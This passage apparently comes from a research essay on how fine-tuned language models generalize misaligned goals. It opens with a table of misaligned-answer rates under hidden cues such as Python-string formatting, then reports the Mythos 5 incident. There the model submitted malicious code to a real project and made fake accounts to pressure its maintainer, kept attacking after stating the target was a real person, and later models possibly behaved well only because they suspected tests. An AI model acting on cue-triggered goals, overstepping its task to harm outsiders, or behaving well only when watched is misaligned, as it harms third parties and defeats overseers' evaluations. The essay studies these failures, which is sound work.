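| The same mixture (GPT-4.1) | Format the answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
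| Insecure code written for teaching (GPT-4.1) | The answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats (GPT-4o) | Format the answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |

The disagreement criterion helps to explain these results. When all the training data are insecure code, "harm the user" fits them. Adding harmless chats rules that goal out, but "harm the user when the conversation resembles the insecure code" still fits. Dilution therefore removes the goal that ordinary tests would catch and leaves one that they miss. It is still worth doing, since Dubiński and colleagues found that such interventions often reduce misaligned answers even when the cue is present. The effect also varies between models, and the cue about a class raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to only 0.3%.

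Most people would find the goal "be harmful when asked for a Python string" as contrived as "grue" and give it almost no weight, yet it describes how these models behaved. The objection to contrived goals is still right about counting, but a designer can't dismiss a goal just because it looks artificial.

Some instructions even trigger the behaviour they forbid. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. They meant the instruction to confine the behaviour to role-play, and without it most of the models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. But they often did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. The results varied greatly with the random seed. When told to be funny when role-playing, some models never gave that name and others gave it in up to 90% of answers. An instruction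 and its opposite would be very different under a task-relative measure, but these models responded to the words the two share.

A developer who knows which training examples were harmful can at least test the features that set them apart, such as fish or code formatting. The developer might also flag some of these prompts using the distance from harmful training data that Li and colleagues measured inside a model. Neither method helps much if the developer doesn't know the harmful examples are there.

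Another possible cue for a model is its belief that it is being tested. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that required retrieving a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

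Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it might have attacked because it took them for part of the exercise. The technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation. When the model resumes a long task, it starts from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer.

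After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But its attack rate didn't fall, and it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. So a belief that the target wasn't real doesn't explain the attacks well. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task. All the clearly invalid arguments they found in its answers supported the view that the maintainer was simulated.

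The goals "complete the task" and "complete the task without harming outsiders" lead to the same behavior in most exercises but not in this one. The criterion would have flagged the situation if someone had listed both goals. But a designer couldn't have learned which goal the model followed by asking it, because its behavior seems to have depended on whether it was answering a question or working on a task. The facts about the maintainer were the same in both cases. Several other models also attacked after answering that an attack would do harm, though for some of them the gap between answer and action nearly disappeared when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

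In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while the later Claude models Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in 0.3% and 0%. The later models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, a possibility that Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned in only 2% of runs. The later models' good behaviour fits both "leave outsiders alone" and "leave outsiders alone when this looks like a test". These goals lead to the same behaviour in every test that the model recognizes, but may lead to different behaviour in real use.

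A model can also be wrong about which situation it is in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Models can make this mistake in ordinary work too. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic. They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as evidence of misalignment even when the model has said that nothing in the test is real.

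Good behaviour is harder to interpret. If the list of goals included "behave well only when tested", all real use would be flagged as off-distribution. That is correct for that goal, but it doesn't help a developer decide where to look. More tests can rule the goal out only if the model doesn't recognize them as tests. AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic.
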